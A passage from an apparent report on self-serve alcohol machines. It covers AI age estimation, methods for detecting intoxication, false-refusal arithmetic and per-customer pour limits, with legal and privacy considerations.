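If the threshold were the legal age of 18, two in five 17-year-olds would pass, because the software would only have to overestimate their age by one year. With a threshold of 25, it would have to overestimate by eight years, but four in ten 26-year-olds and one in ten 30-year-olds would have to show ID. Where the legal age is 21, a threshold of 25 lets through one in ten 20-year-olds, and a threshold of 28 protects about as well as 25 does in Britain. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also measured how often the software estimated people aged 14 to 20 to be 28 or older.

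Real errors do not follow a neat curve, so measured rates matter more. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25, meaning the share of under-18s whom the software places at 25 or over, as 0.017, plus or minus 0.010. An algorithm from the German company Dermalog achieved this in NIST's results of 15 May 2026. At that rate, if 100 under-18s tried to buy beer from a machine, about two (roughly one to three, given the margin of error) would pass without showing ID. The machine would ask the rest for a document. Most would presumably have none that worked, but a few might have a brother's licence, and the age estimate would not stop them.

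Progress has been fast. In the first round, in 2024, the rates on immigration-office photographs ran from 0.047 to 0.353, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST*. The weakest algorithm would have let 35 of the 100 through. On border photographs, the best rate was 0.130. Border officers take those pictures with a webcam, often in poor light and with the head at an angle, according to NIST's *daon_001*, a results page for one company's software. A cabinet in a dim lobby probably takes pictures more like these than like posed portraits against a white wall, so the operator should ask the supplier for results on poor images and then measure the error on the installed camera.

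No single age estimation product is best. Singal's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (2026) reports that rankings change with the threshold, the image resolution and the mix of ages and demographic groups. NIST's tests also leave out attempts to cheat, such as heavy make-up or a photograph held up to the lens. An unattended machine needs separate software to check that a live person is standing in front of it.

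### Estimation as a prompt for staff

Police in Cumbria and Lancashire, in north-west England, supply age-estimation devices called MyCheckr to venues that fail test purchases, which are staged attempts to buy that check whether the seller refuses. Asian Trader's *Cumbria and Lancashire police turn to MyCheckr to tackle underage sales* describes the device as a camera that shows staff a red or green light. After reviewing the licence of a shop in Preston, the authorities made the device compulsory there for every alcohol sale, alongside a physical or digital proof-of-age check. The device is not connected to the till, so an assistant can see a red light and still sell the bottle, although a Cumbrian sergeant told the magazine that it "removes human error". In an automated dispenser, the age estimate would have to control the lock.

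There is little evidence that AI age estimation stops underage sales. Grocery Gazette's *AI age estimation technology being rolled out in shops after initial trial* (2023) describes a trial in Bestway shops in early 2022, in which 70% of staff found that the technology guided their judgement effectively and 75% believed that it deterred under-18s. The article reports these opinions but gives no count of refusals. Checks by staff alone do leave room for improvement. Cheltenham Borough Council's *Alcohol test purchase operation conducted in collaboration with Gloucestershire Constabulary* (2026) records that four of nine shops in Cheltenham sold alcohol to an underage tester in August 2026, although nine shops are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

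The police scheme may conflict with government guidance. OfDIA says that age estimation cannot "support alcohol sales" and that licensees may not use it even for testing. Read narrowly, this forbids only accepting an estimate in place of ID, which the Preston shop does not do. But the wording could also cover using an estimate to prompt staff, so a shop whose licence requires the device could face contradictory instructions. Its owner would be wise to get the licensing authority's answer in writing. *Luciditi integrates IDV into ITL MyCheckr to enable checks for UK alcohol sales* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the device can now also check digital ID, which partly avoids the problem.

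### Borrowed proof and older friends

A forged card can fool a scanner that only reads the date of birth. Even a scanner that detects forgeries will accept a borrowed card unless it also checks that the card belongs to the buyer. Digital proof is much harder to forge because the terminal checks it electronically, but an older brother can still give his sister his phone and PIN. She would then have to resemble him closely to pass a live face comparison or, with the photo method, convince the assistant that she is the person in the photo. OfDIA acknowledges the sibling problem and expects providers to manage it but does not prescribe how, so a licensee has to ask each provider how it does so.

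None of these checks detects an adult buying for a minor, because the adult's card is genuine, the face matches, and the age estimate is correct. The signs of such a sale are usually outside the camera's view, such as teenagers waiting by the door or one of them handing the adult cash a minute earlier. La Galere's proposed safeguards in Florida, which included a fingerprint check, would not have caught it either. Staff or a remote attendant who can see the surroundings might notice, and the machine can at least show them repeated large purchases.

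### Uneven errors

A dispenser whose software tends to overestimate ages in one group will sell to more children in that group, and one whose software tends to underestimate them will ask more of the group's adults for ID. Hanaoka and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on sex, region of birth, age and image quality, and on how these combined. In the May 2026 results, an algorithm from Onfido wrongly placed 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men below the test's age threshold, and these rates were among the best NIST had recorded. Biometric Update does not give the threshold, so the rates cannot be applied directly to the beer example, but a shop with the same pattern would ask adult men for ID about twice as often as adult women.

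Skin tone is harder to judge from the published results. NIST groups its results by region of birth, such as East Africa or South Asia, as a strong indicator of ethnicity, but people born in one region can differ widely in skin tone. The gaps between groups have been narrowing. Innovatrics, for example, brought its average error for both East African men and East African women below 3.5 years, the level at which NIST flags a result in yellow. An operator still has to check the groups who use the machine, and to count wrongful sales and ID requests separately, because a single average can hide a high rate of either.

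If the software wrongly places an adult under 25, she can still buy by showing a card. A machine with no card reader will wrongly refuse her every time she tries.

### What the machine keeps

A clerk soon forgets the name on a licence, but a machine can store a copy of the licence and an image of the customer's face. Those records could show who buys alcohol or cannabis, how often and at what hour. If they are stolen, the customer cannot change her face as she could replace a payment card. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, raised privacy concerns about the Austin machine and suggested that businesses disclose how they use customers' data. The machine's owner replied that it only performs a match and does not upload pictures to a database.

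The maker's reply is stronger for age estimation. Hanaoka and colleagues note that this method can work without keeping a photo or any biometric data derived from one. In *Could AI make alcohol age-verification easier?* (FoodNavigator, 2024), Innovative Technology, which makes MyCheckr, says its software runs on the device, works offline and stores nothing. An operator can test the offline claim by unplugging the network cable. Checking whether the device stores anything takes an inspection or an audit, which the contract should allow for.

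Some useful features require storing customers' data. A shop that enrols regular customers by fingerprint has to keep a record to compare later scans with. Keeping an old photograph can make age estimates more accurate. Slides that NIST published in 2025 show one algorithm's average error falling from 3.02 to 1.99 years when it was also given an earlier picture of the same person at a known age. An operator would have to justify storing customers' faces to reduce the error by about a year, when an ID check would establish the customer's age.

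The law may also require records that the technology does not need. Utah requires licensees to keep scanned information for seven days. Under New Hampshire's video rule, a bar could end up with footage of everyone who poured a beer, even if its software stores no faces.

Digital proof can show a customer's age without revealing their identity. OfDIA notes that in most cases a licensee needs to know only that the customer is old enough and is the rightful holder of the proof. OfDIA's *What are the certification requirements for digital verification services...* (2026) describes a service that derives a bare proof of age from a verified identity, so that the customer's app stores only the proof. The shop then holds no name or address that could be leaked, although the company that checked the customer's passport at enrolment did see those details. A live face comparison also needs a stored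 reference image. A licensee should ask where that image is kept, because a breach of the provider's server could expose everyone who enrolled, while a breach of one customer's phone exposes only that customer's face.

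## Detecting that a buyer is intoxicated

Unlike age, sobriety can't be proved with a document. Bar staff judge it from how a buyer walks, talks and handles money, and a machine that pours drinks without staff needs another way to assess it. How accurate that method must be depends partly on how accurate staff are, which researchers have measured since the 1990s by sending actors into bars to play drunk.

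### Actors in Stockholm and elsewhere

In 1996 a Stockholm research group called STAD hired two male actors to order beer. A panel of bar staff, managers, police officers and licensing officials trained them to play a man too drunk to be served lawfully. The actor staggered, slurred his speech, struggled to fix his gaze, leaned over the bar and fumbled with his money, while an observer checked that he played the scene the same way each time. Staff refused to serve the actors in 5% of 92 attempts (Elgán, Andréasson and Gripenberg, 2024, *Long-term effects of an alcohol prevention program at licensed premises*).

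STAD then started two-day courses for bar staff, including three hours on handling conflict, and the licensing board increased its inspections from about 1,600 in 1997 to more than 4,000 in 2016. Staff refused to serve actors playing drunk customers in 47% of 103 attempts in 1999 and 70% of 100 attempts in 2001. For 2016, the researchers trained eight actors with film of the earlier ones so that they would look equally drunk. Staff refused 112 of their 146 attempts, or 77%.

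The courses may not explain the whole rise in refusals. By 1999 refusals had risen just as much in the part of the city used for comparison, which the researchers attributed to bar staff changing jobs so often. The contrast is clearer at two sports arenas, where staff, who had not taken the course, refused 32% of attempts, while trained staff at nearby bars refused 68%. Two years after STAD adapted its programme for the arenas, the refusal rate there had risen to 57%.

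One of the eight actors in 2016 was refused on 48% of his attempts and another on 96%, although both played the same scene. Elgán and colleagues suspect that personal traits such as physical appearance caused the difference. If so, a drunk customer's chance of getting another beer depends on these traits as well as on how drunk he looks.

Staff in most other places refuse far less often. For *Factors associated with over-serving at drinking establishments*, Buvik and Rossow (2015) sent actors in their twenties to 153 venues in Oslo, Trondheim and Bergen. Bartenders served them on 347 of 425 attempts, or 82%, according to The Spirits Business. They served them more often where the music was loud, the lighting was poor and many customers were already drunk. Loud music would also hamper a microphone, and poor lighting a camera.

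*Study finds restaurants, bars still serving alcohol to intoxicated patrons* (Norton, 2024) reports that only 21% of 300 bars and restaurants tested in the San Francisco Bay Area refused service, and that they refused women far more often than men (31% against 8%). *Sales to Apparently Intoxicated Customers in Three States* (Buller, Woodall and colleagues, 2024) found that staff served an apparently drunk actor on 72% of visits in California but on about half in New Mexico and Washington, where server training is better established. The highest rate was in Minnesota, where about 400 establishments served the actors 98% of the time, according to Newswise's *Restaurants and Bars Overserve Alcohol Despite Policy Designed to Deter Them*, though the researchers ran that test during the pandemic, when many bars were short of staff.

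A supplier who promises that its detector "beats a bartender" should specify which bartenders it was compared with, because refusal rates vary widely. Staff refused to serve 77 in 100 actors playing obviously drunk customers in Stockholm, but only 2 in 100 in Minnesota. Because the actor who ordered always played drunk, these tests do not measure how often the same staff refuse sober customers.

### Seeing the signs and serving anyway

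Evidence suggests that when bartenders serve drunk customers, they have usually noticed the signs and poured anyway. A detector can help only when the bartender misses the signs.

Feltmann, Gripenberg and Elgán (2020), in *Compliance to the Alcohol Law*, tested all 12 bars at a Swedish music festival with about 50,000 visitors. In each of 52 attempts, an actor pretending to be drunk tried to buy beer, and observers rated how much attention the server paid to his drunkenness, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very clearly"). About four in ten servers scored 4 or 5 before he ordered, and 51 of 52 did once he was slurring his order at the counter. Servers still sold him beer on 14 attempts, and in at least 13 of these the server had clearly reacted to his condition. They sold to him on half of the attempts between seven and nine in the evening and on only a tenth after eleven.

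Holmes, summarising studies from several countries, reports that follow-up interviews consistently found the same thing. Some bar staff replaced drinks the actor had spilled or talked him into buying more than he had asked for. *Dronkenschap en doorschenken* (2025), a Dutch factsheet on overserving from the Trimbos Institute, gives one reason, which is that staff find it hard to recognise drunkenness and then hard to refuse a customer who may turn nasty.

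The best argument for automating refusal is that bartenders can be too nervous to stop serving a drunk customer. A tap that locks by itself spares them from having to refuse, but a detector that only shows staff a warning light, like the age-estimation devices in Lancashire shops, would still leave the decision to them.

The actors, however, were easy cases, because their trainers had them show unmistakable signs of drunkenness. Buller and colleagues found that staff served more often when the signs were less obvious. People also do poorly at judging drunkenness from short videos. Mehta, Katta and Yadav (2018), in *DIF*, collected clips of drunk and sober people from the internet, and human viewers sorted their test clips correctly 69.7% of the time. Of the 948 clips, 642 showed people labelled drunk, so a viewer who answered "drunk" every time would have scored 67.7%. The viewers saw only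 brief clips and could not smell anyone's breath or ask a question, so a bartender should do better. But someone watching a self-pour tap through a security camera is limited in much the same way as the viewers were.

### Alcohol in the body and drunkenness that shows

The actors were only pretending to be drunk, so a breath sensor on the beer tap would have correctly let them all buy, while a camera that recognised staggering and fumbling should have refused them. The driver who left the lodge in Newport was over the driving limit but looked sober to the bartender, so a breath sensor would probably have refused her and a camera probably would not.

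Liquor laws mostly define intoxication by its signs. In Liquor Control Victoria's two-step test, alcohol matters only as the cause of those signs. Staff in Britain also have to refuse intoxicated customers, and *An exploratory randomised controlled trial of a premises-level intervention*, a trial planned there, noted that staff would judge intoxication subjectively and not from breath readings. North Carolina prosecutors must show that the server knew the customer was intoxicated. Denning (2016), in *Bartenders’ Duty to Cut Off Service to Intoxicated Patrons*, explains that the state's regulator sets no firm rule and tells servers to use their "own good judgment". She guesses that police officers judging fitness to drive have a far lower threshold for intoxication than servers do.

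An operator who installs a breath sensor must therefore choose a cut-off that these rules do not supply. The obvious candidate, the drink-driving limit, would exclude many people whom a bar may lawfully serve. For *Virtual Breathalyzer* (2016), Nassi, Rokach and Elovici breath-tested 30 customers as they were leaving three bars that offered unlimited drinks. Between 16% and 35% were over the driving limit, depending on the country whose limit was used. A tap set to those limits would have refused them, though many may have shown no sign that a bartender would have had to act on.

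A camera follows the legal test more closely than a breath sensor but does less for safety, because a driver's risk of crashing depends on how much alcohol is in her blood, not on how well she hides its effects. A breath reading may also change the operator's legal position where liability depends on what the seller knew, because a stored reading of 0.15% is evidence that the operator knew something a bartender without a sensor would not have known.

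### Breath and skin

A breath analyser measures the alcohol in exhaled air by the infrared light the alcohol absorbs or the electric current it generates in a fuel cell. Police use these devices, and every other method has to be checked against them or a blood test. *Detection of Intoxicated Individuals from Facial Video Sequences* (Baroutian, Aghaei and Moghaddam, 2025) lists the practical drawbacks: calibration drifts, humidity and other vapours disturb the sensor, and customers have to breathe into a shared device.

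Timing is a bigger problem at a bar. Nassi and colleagues waited 15 minutes after each customer's last drink before taking a breath sample, as police do, because alcohol left in the mouth can inflate the reading. Self-pour customers often come back for another drink as soon as they finish one, so the operator would have to keep the tap locked for 15 minutes or accept some readings that are far too high. A sober friend could also take the test for the customer, so the machine would need a camera to check that the person who blew is the person who pours.

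Some devices worn on the wrist or ankle measure alcohol that escapes through the skin, and a self-pour wristband could in principle contain such a sensor. Gharani, Suffoletto and colleagues (2017), in *An Artificial Neural Network for Gait Analysis*, decided against using them in their study of drinkers because the devices were costly, detected small amounts of alcohol less well than people's own reports, and could lag behind the drinking by up to several hours. With that delay, a fast drinker might finish a fourth pint before the band registered the first. Skin sensors are better suited to helping courts find out whether someone drank in the last week than to controlling a tap, where each sale must be allowed or refused immediately.

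### Faces

Researchers keep trying cameras because they can work from a distance without the customer's help, but pictures of people known to be drunk are hard to get. Mehta and colleagues searched YouTube and the streaming site Periscope for phrases such as "drunk review" and "drunk challenge", and took the title and caption as proof. They gathered 91 drunk and 78 sober videos and cut them into ten-second clips. Their best software for faces alone classified 77% of the test clips correctly, and adding the voice raised that to 88%. Always answering "drunk" would have been correct for 67.7%.

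Nobody measured how much the people in the videos had drunk, and some may have been barely tipsy or acting drunk. Mehta and colleagues also point out that some of the drunk videos were darker and of lower resolution than the sober ones, so the software could have scored well partly by recognising bad lighting. A detector with that flaw would tend to classify everybody in a dim bar as drunk.

Baroutian and colleagues published a more accurate system in December 2025, which they call a recurrent fusion model. It cuts a video into shots and keeps those that contain a face. In every frame it locates 68 points around the eyes, mouth, nose and jaw, and one part of the software tracks how these points move relative to each other. Another part analyses the moving image itself, including skin texture and the sway of the head. The software then combines the two results using weights learned in training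 (0.53 for the points and 0.47 for the image).

The system classified 95.82% of test clips correctly. The researchers cut 202 YouTube videos, half of drunk people and half of sober ones, into 3,542 clips. They report no alcohol measurements for the people shown. They soundly kept anyone from appearing in both the training and test sets, but with a fifth of the data held back for testing, the result rests on roughly forty people. They also report that 97.7% of the clips the system labeled drunk showed drunk people, and that it found 97.7% of the drunk clips. If the test set was divided equally between drunk and sober clips, those figures would imply an accuracy of 97.7%, not 95.82%.

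They checked which parts of the picture influenced the result and found that the system relied mainly on the eyes, mouth and jaw. That counts against the suspicion that it only recognised bad lighting, but doesn't rule it out, because they collected the videos in much the same way as Mehta and colleagues, and rescaling them all to one resolution does not correct for differences in lighting.

For a dispenser, the kinds of errors the software makes matter more than its average accuracy. The software tended to classify sober people as drunk when they closed their eyes for long, looked down or tilted their heads. A customer at a self-pour tap looks down and tilts her head to watch the glass fill, so an operator would need to place the camera where it sees her before she pours. The software also tended to miss drunk people who had neutral expressions and moved their faces little, and a quiet drunk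 customer alone at a tap may well look like that.

Baroutian and colleagues also review older approaches. Some use thermal cameras, because drinking tends to cool the forehead and warm the nose. One such system was right about 76% of the time on 41 people, or 86% using the forehead alone, though a customer who had just come in from the cold would presumably distort the readings. Software that measured cheek redness reached 79%, but some people, many of them of Asian descent, flush after very little alcohol. Another face system scored up to 94% within particular age groups but only 42% to 45%, no better than chance, when its developers tested it across different age groups.

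### Walking and other movement

Alcohol disturbs balance, so researchers have tried to detect intoxication from the way people walk. One group, whose work Baroutian and colleagues summarise, filmed people in goggles that simulate drunkenness and trained software on their silhouettes. The software identified the goggle-wearers with 74.9% accuracy. Goggles disturb a sober person's vision, whereas alcohol also affects muscles, attention and mood, so the result shows that a camera can detect an unsteady walk but gives little evidence that it can detect intoxication.

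Nassi and colleagues came closest to real conditions. They stopped people arriving at the three bars, before the first drink, and fitted them with smart glasses, a watch, a fitness band and, if they had a back pocket, a phone. Each person walked in any direction for 16 seconds while the devices recorded eight seconds of movement. Participants walked again 15 minutes after their last drink, then blew into a police breathalyser. The software worked from the change between each person's sober walk and their later one.

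The system detected every drunk person while wrongly flagging 5% of the sober ones. The reported area under the curve was 0.95, which means the software would give a randomly chosen drunk person a higher score than a randomly chosen sober one 95% of the time. These results are impressive, but the study had only 30 participants. Between 16% and 35% of them were over the limit, so "every drunk person" means somewhere between five and ten people. Four in five participants were men, and most were in their early twenties.

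Gharani and colleagues asked ten young adults with a history of heavy drinking to walk five steps in a straight line, with a phone in a pocket, every hour on weekend evenings. Software then estimated their blood alcohol from the phone's motion sensors. The researchers compared these estimates with levels calculated from the number of drinks each person reported, because they had no breath readings. That calculation has large errors of its own, and participants answered only 32% of the prompts. The study makes it plausible that a phone can detect drunkenness, but it gives no reliable figure for how often it does so.

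More recent work on e-scooters has better measurements. Capuccini and Pai (2026), in *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control*, used data from 25 people who rode around an indoor track while sober and again at alcohol levels of about 0.05% and 0.08%, which a police-grade breathalyser confirmed. Sensors recorded the scooter's motion and throttle. When set to raise false alarms on at most about 2.3% of sober rides, the system detected 91% of rides at the higher level and 50% at the lower, typically within half a minute. Here too, the software needed other rides by the same person to learn how they normally ride.

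A bar could obtain such a baseline only with effort. It might record a customer's walk from the door to the wristband desk and compare it with her walk to the tap later in the evening. This would work for someone who arrived sober and drank too much on the premises, but not for someone who arrived drunk, because the software would be comparing one drunken walk with another and would find no change.

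### Speech

A robot bartender that takes spoken orders already has a microphone, so analysing speech would need little extra equipment. The usual test material is the Alcohol Language Corpus, a collection of German recordings of people speaking while sober and after measured amounts of alcohol. Baroutian and colleagues report two recent results on it, 70.9% and 73.3%. Both are averages of the success rates on drunk and on sober speech, so guessing would score 50%. Mehta and colleagues got a much higher score, 87.55%, from the sound of internet videos, but the lower scores are probably the better guide because people recording a "drunk review" have a reason to sound drunk.

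*Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) describes a trial of intoxication detection for cars. Participants drank a dose of alcohol calculated from their sex and weight to bring their alcohol concentration to about 0.08%. Researchers recorded them before drinking and again about 30 minutes afterwards, and the software had to tell the two recordings apart. The researchers describe the software as a rough indicator of impairment and state explicitly that it is not a definitive detector of intoxication.

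Customers have no reason to speak at a self-pour tap, and a microphone at a busy bar picks up other people's voices. Mehta and colleagues found that their voice software failed on people who said little, although their face software sometimes got those cases right.

A dispenser in a bar would have to judge strangers with no sober recording for comparison, and none of these tests reproduced those conditions. Nassi and colleagues tested real bar customers, but they had a recording of each one's sober walk.

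### How many refusals would be wrong

Even an accurate detector refuses mostly sober buyers when few buyers are drunk. Suppose 1,000 people try to buy beer from a cabinet, 50 of them are drunk, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of drunk buyers and 90% of sober ones. It refuses 45 of the drunk buyers and wrongly serves the other five. It also refuses 95 of the 950 sober buyers, so about two in three of its 140 refusals are wrong.

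There are 19 sober buyers for every drunk one, so a small error rate among sober buyers produces more refusals than a high detection rate among drunk ones. The table shows the effect of changing the share of drunk buyers. In the last two rows, the share stays at 5% and the operator moves the cut-off on the same detector, assuming that the scores of drunk and sober buyers follow bell curves.

| Drunk buyers per 1,000 | Right about drunk buyers | Right about sober buyers | Drunk buyers it refuses | Drunk buyers it serves | Sober buyers it refuses | Share of refusals that are false |
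|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 92% |
| 50 | 90% | 90% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 68% |
| 200 | 90% | 90% | 180 | 20 | 80 | 31% |
| 330 | 90% | 90% | 297 | 33 | 67 | 18% |
| 50 (stricter cut-off) | 98% | 70% | 49 | 1 | 285 | 85% |
| 50 (looser cut-off) | 70% | 98% | 35 | 15 | 19 | 35% |

The fourth row resembles the Swedish festival, where an earlier survey had found about one visitor in three heavily intoxicated. A detector tolerable there would be nearly useless in a hotel lobby at lunchtime, where nine in ten of its refusals would be false. An operator can therefore learn little from a supplier's accuracy figure until it has estimated what share of its customers are drunk at each time of day. Results from test sets with equal numbers of drunk and sober people, such as the one used by Baroutian and colleagues, do not show this problem.

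With the stricter cut-off, the machine serves only one drunk buyer but turns away 285 sober people, more than a quarter of its customers. Few operators would keep using it. With the looser cut-off, it turns away 19 sober people and serves 15 drunk ones. The scooter system has a better combination of rates. If it worked equally well on people buying beer, which nobody has shown, it would refuse about 45 of 50 buyers at 0.08% and about 22 sober ones, so one refusal in three would be false. If the 50 buyers were at 0.05% instead, it would catch only 25.

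Capuccini and Pai's method of choosing a cut-off would also suit a bar. They recorded the highest score from each sober ride and set the alarm at the top of that range. An operator could do the same with customers staff know to be sober, using the highest score from each whole visit. Testing one moment per customer would understate false refusals, because the camera checks a self-pour customer at every pour. If each check had an independent 10% chance of error, a sober customer who poured four times would have a 34% chance of at least one false refusal.

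A detector can also pass doubtful buyers to a member of staff instead of refusing them. In the 5% example, staff would then check 140 people instead of 1,000, and could clear most of the 95 sober ones with a short conversation. If staff turned away drunk customers as often as in Stockholm in 2016, they would stop about 35 of the 45 the machine flagged, so 15 of the original 50 would be served. A machine refusing on its own would serve only 5 of the 50, but it would also refuse all 95 sober customers it flagged. If staff behaved as in Minnesota, they would stop almost none of the drunk customers.

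### People who look drunk and are not

The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone whose ordinary walk or face resembles drunkenness will be wrongly refused every time, at every machine running the same software. If 10 of the 1,000 buyers have such a condition and the detector always refuses them, its overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, so a supplier's advertised accuracy would not reveal the problem.

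Many of the signs of intoxication that human staff look for are also symptoms of illness. The Victorian Government's *Managing intoxicated patrons* lists difficulty walking straight, bumping into furniture and rambling conversation, and a stroke or multiple sclerosis can cause all three. Liquor Control Victoria therefore tells staff to consider whether a customer has a physical or mental disability before refusing service. A bartender can do that by talking to the customer, although some do not listen to the answer, as when an Irish pub turned out a man with a brain tumour.

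Detectors can mistake signs of a medical condition for drunkenness, and their developers have mostly not measured how often this happens. Gharani and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical condition that affected walking, thinking or memory, which is reasonable in a small first study but leaves no evidence about the people most at risk of being wrongly refused. Drooping eyelids or a neck condition could produce the closed eyes and tilted head that misled Baroutian and colleagues' software. Speech software trained on drunk and sober voices would have to classify a man who has slurred since his stroke as one or the other.

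Comparing a person's walk with an earlier recording of it reduces this error. A man who always limps will limp in both recordings, so only a change in his walk would count as a sign of intoxication. But the operator would have to store a record of how he moves, which raises the same privacy problems as storing faces, and a condition that worsens as he tires during the evening would still look like intoxication.

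Sensors that measure alcohol in the breath or through the skin do not flag disability as drunkenness, because they respond to alcohol and not to behaviour. Only the breath test is fast enough for a tap, though someone with severe lung disease may be unable to blow for long enough. In places with a legal test like Victoria's, a camera or a member of staff could sensibly check for signs of intoxication first, and a breath test could then help to establish whether alcohol is the cause. A customer stopped by the machine could choose to blow, and a zero would release the tap. The zero would count without a 15-minute wait, because alcohol left in the mouth raises a reading and does not lower it.

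The test should remain her choice, since a disabled woman who must blow into a tube in front of the queue before every glass of wine is still treated worse than everyone else. She also needs a person to appeal to. The machine should call staff whenever a customer shows strong signs of intoxication but blows zero, because low blood sugar and strokes can also cause sudden slurring and swaying, and the customer may need an ambulance.

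## Fixed limits on quantity and frequency

A machine can refuse a sale without judging the buyer if the law or the operator has fixed a quantity in advance. It counts what it has released to one wristband, driving licence or checkout basket, and stops at the limit. This refusal is a hard stop, meaning that the buyer cannot argue past it and the software cannot lift it by itself. A sober man whose limp could be mistaken for drunkenness gets the same allowance as everyone else. However, the machine counts only what it and any connected machines have released.

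### A running tally of drinks

A flow meter in a self-pour tap adds each pour to the total linked to the customer's wristband, and the valve closes at the limit, even if the glass is only half full. In New Hampshire, the limit is 32 ounces of beer or of cider up to 6% alcohol, or 10 ounces of wine.

When staff reactivate the band, the count resets to zero, and New Hampshire's statute itself sets no total for the evening. A system that stores only the current count would show the same figure for a customer starting her second allowance and one starting her fifth. The software should also keep the evening's total and display it to whoever reactivates the band. The Beverage Journal, writing about a similar rule, describes reactivation as the point when staff check whether a guest has drunk too much, and refuse if so. Staff can make that check better when they can see that a guest has poured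 64 ounces in 90 minutes than when they can judge only by her appearance.

Other states set different limits. Michigan's limit of 32 ounces per activation at a wall tap applies to wine as well as beer, and the Michigan Legislature allows wine servings of up to 12 ounces. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Self-dispensing wine machines and self-service beer taps*, a wine card holds 10 ounces, dispensed in servings of up to five ounces, and a customer may buy two cards at a time. All these limits are in ounces of drink, so an operator who wants to compare them has to convert the ounces into blood alcohol.

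### The Widmark formula

The usual tool is an equation that, according to *Review of Ethanol Intoxication Sensing Technologies and Techniques*, Erik Widmark and a colleague introduced in 1924:

BAC = A ÷ (r × W) − β × t

A is the alcohol drunk, in grams, and W is the drinker's weight in kilograms. r is the volume, in litres per kilogram of body weight, through which the alcohol spreads. β is the rate at which the body eliminates alcohol, and t is the number of hours since drinking began. The result is in grams per litre of blood, and dividing it by ten gives the percentage used for driving limits.

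Alcohol spreads through the water in the body, and women on average have less water per kilogram than men, so r is lower for them. Common textbook values are 0.55 for women and 0.68 for men. *The impact of total body water on breath alcohol calculations* adds that women probably also break down less alcohol in the stomach before it reaches the blood, although the women in its experiment eliminated it faster afterwards.

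Thirty-two American fluid ounces (946 millilitres) of a 6% drink contains 57 millilitres of pure alcohol, which weighs about 45 grams. For a 60 kg woman, r × W is 33, so 45 / 33 gives 1.36 grams per litre, or 0.14%. For a 90 kg man, r × W is about 61, which gives 0.07%. Neither figure subtracts the alcohol the body eliminates over time. The same allowance therefore puts her well over the usual American driving limit of 0.08% and him just under it.

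Drinking slowly helps less than people might expect. According to Wu and Benowitz (2025), *Theoretical and retrograde calculation of blood alcohol*, the Academy Standards Board, an American forensic standards body, recommends that experts working backwards from a blood test assume the body clears alcohol at a rate (β) of 0.01 to 0.025 percentage points an hour. If the woman took two hours to drink her 32 ounces, she would still end at between 0.09% and 0.12%, and the man at between 0.02% and 0.05%.

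The table applies the same calculation to several allowances, again before elimination. It assumes beer at 6% and wine at 13%.

| Allowance | Alcohol | 60 kg woman | 90 kg man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 oz of beer, for comparison | 22 g | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| New Hampshire, 10 oz of wine | 30 g | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| Michigan table tap, a quarter of 96 oz of beer | 34 g | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| New Hampshire or Michigan wall tap, 32 oz of beer | 45 g | 0.14% | 0.07% |
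| Washington, two wine cards (20 oz) | 61 g | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Michigan wall tap, 32 oz of wine | 97 g | 0.29% | 0.16% |

Michigan's wall-tap rule allows a wine drinker more than twice as much alcohol as a beer drinker before anyone has to check the customer again. New Hampshire's separate wine limit avoids this. An operator in Michigan could avoid it voluntarily by having the software count grams of alcohol, calculated from the volume poured and the alcohol content of each keg.

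Measuring the limit in grams of alcohol would not remove the difference between the two customers. A limit low enough to keep the woman under 0.08% would stop the man at about half the amount that would take him to that level. The operator could set personal limits by sex and weight, but it would have to ask for both, and a customer who wanted more beer could lie. A smaller allowance for everyone is easier to run. At 16 ounces, staff would see the woman at about 0.07%, but they would also see the man twice as often as now, which would raise wage costs and probably lose some goodwill.

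### How far to trust the estimate

The formula's results look much more exact than they are. According to *Pharmacokinetic Analysis of Ethanol in a Human Study*, the classic version assumes that the body absorbs alcohol instantly, spreads it evenly through a single compartment and eliminates it at a constant rate. Drinkers actually absorb alcohol gradually, and more slowly after a meal. Someone who has just finished a drink may therefore pass a staff check and be noticeably drunker half an hour later.

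Blood alcohol also varies among people of the same sex and weight. The Academy Standards Board recommends values of r from 0.43 to 0.73 for women, so the 45 grams could give a 60 kg woman a blood alcohol level anywhere from 0.10% to 0.17%.

Wu and Benowitz describe a case with a better record of drinking than any tap could provide. A 22-year-old factory worker weighing 60 kg drank 144 grams of alcohol over about eight hours, drove away from work and killed another driver. She later testified to exactly what she had drunk and when, but the formula could only place her blood alcohol concentration on leaving work between 0.14% and 0.46%. Including her height narrowed the range to 0.16% to 0.38%. Working backwards from a single breath test later that evening gave a narrower range, 0.26% to 0.31%, than the complete list of drinks did.

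Some machines have nevertheless shown customers an estimate. Smithsonian Magazine's *Cheers! Robot Bartender Mixes Drinks, Senses When You Need a Double Shot* describes Monsieur, a $4,000 machine whose app counted a person's drinks, displayed a projected blood alcohol level and recommended taxi services. The article mentions no level at which Monsieur would stop pouring, and the same software would mix a double for an owner who came home an hour late. An underestimate can do harm, because a customer who reads 0.06% may decide to drive when the true level is 0.09%. The formula is more useful to operators, who can use it to set a cautious limit in advance. Machines can show customers their total in ounces, which they measure accurately.

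### Drinks outside the count

A tally starts at zero when the customer puts on the wristband. The factory worker drank 31 of her 144 grams of alcohol an hour before her shift, so a tap at her workplace would have missed a fifth of the total. If a woman of the same weight drank 31 grams elsewhere and then poured a full 32 ounces of 6% beer, her blood alcohol would reach about 0.23% before subtracting elimination, but the recorded beer would account for only 0.14%.

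Sharing makes the count wrong for everyone involved. If a man fetches a 16-ounce beer for each of two friends, he uses up his 32-ounce allowance without drinking anything, and the tap wrongly refuses him when he comes back for his own. Each friend can still pour a full 32 ounces on top of the beer he brought them.

A tally per table avoids the problem with cards because it does not track individuals. Michigan's 96-ounce limit applies to an order, regardless of how many people are at the table. If a 60 kg woman drank half of a 96-ounce order of 6% beer, the formula would put her blood alcohol at about 0.20%, but the machine's log would be the same as if four people had shared the beer equally.

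### The database for cold remedies

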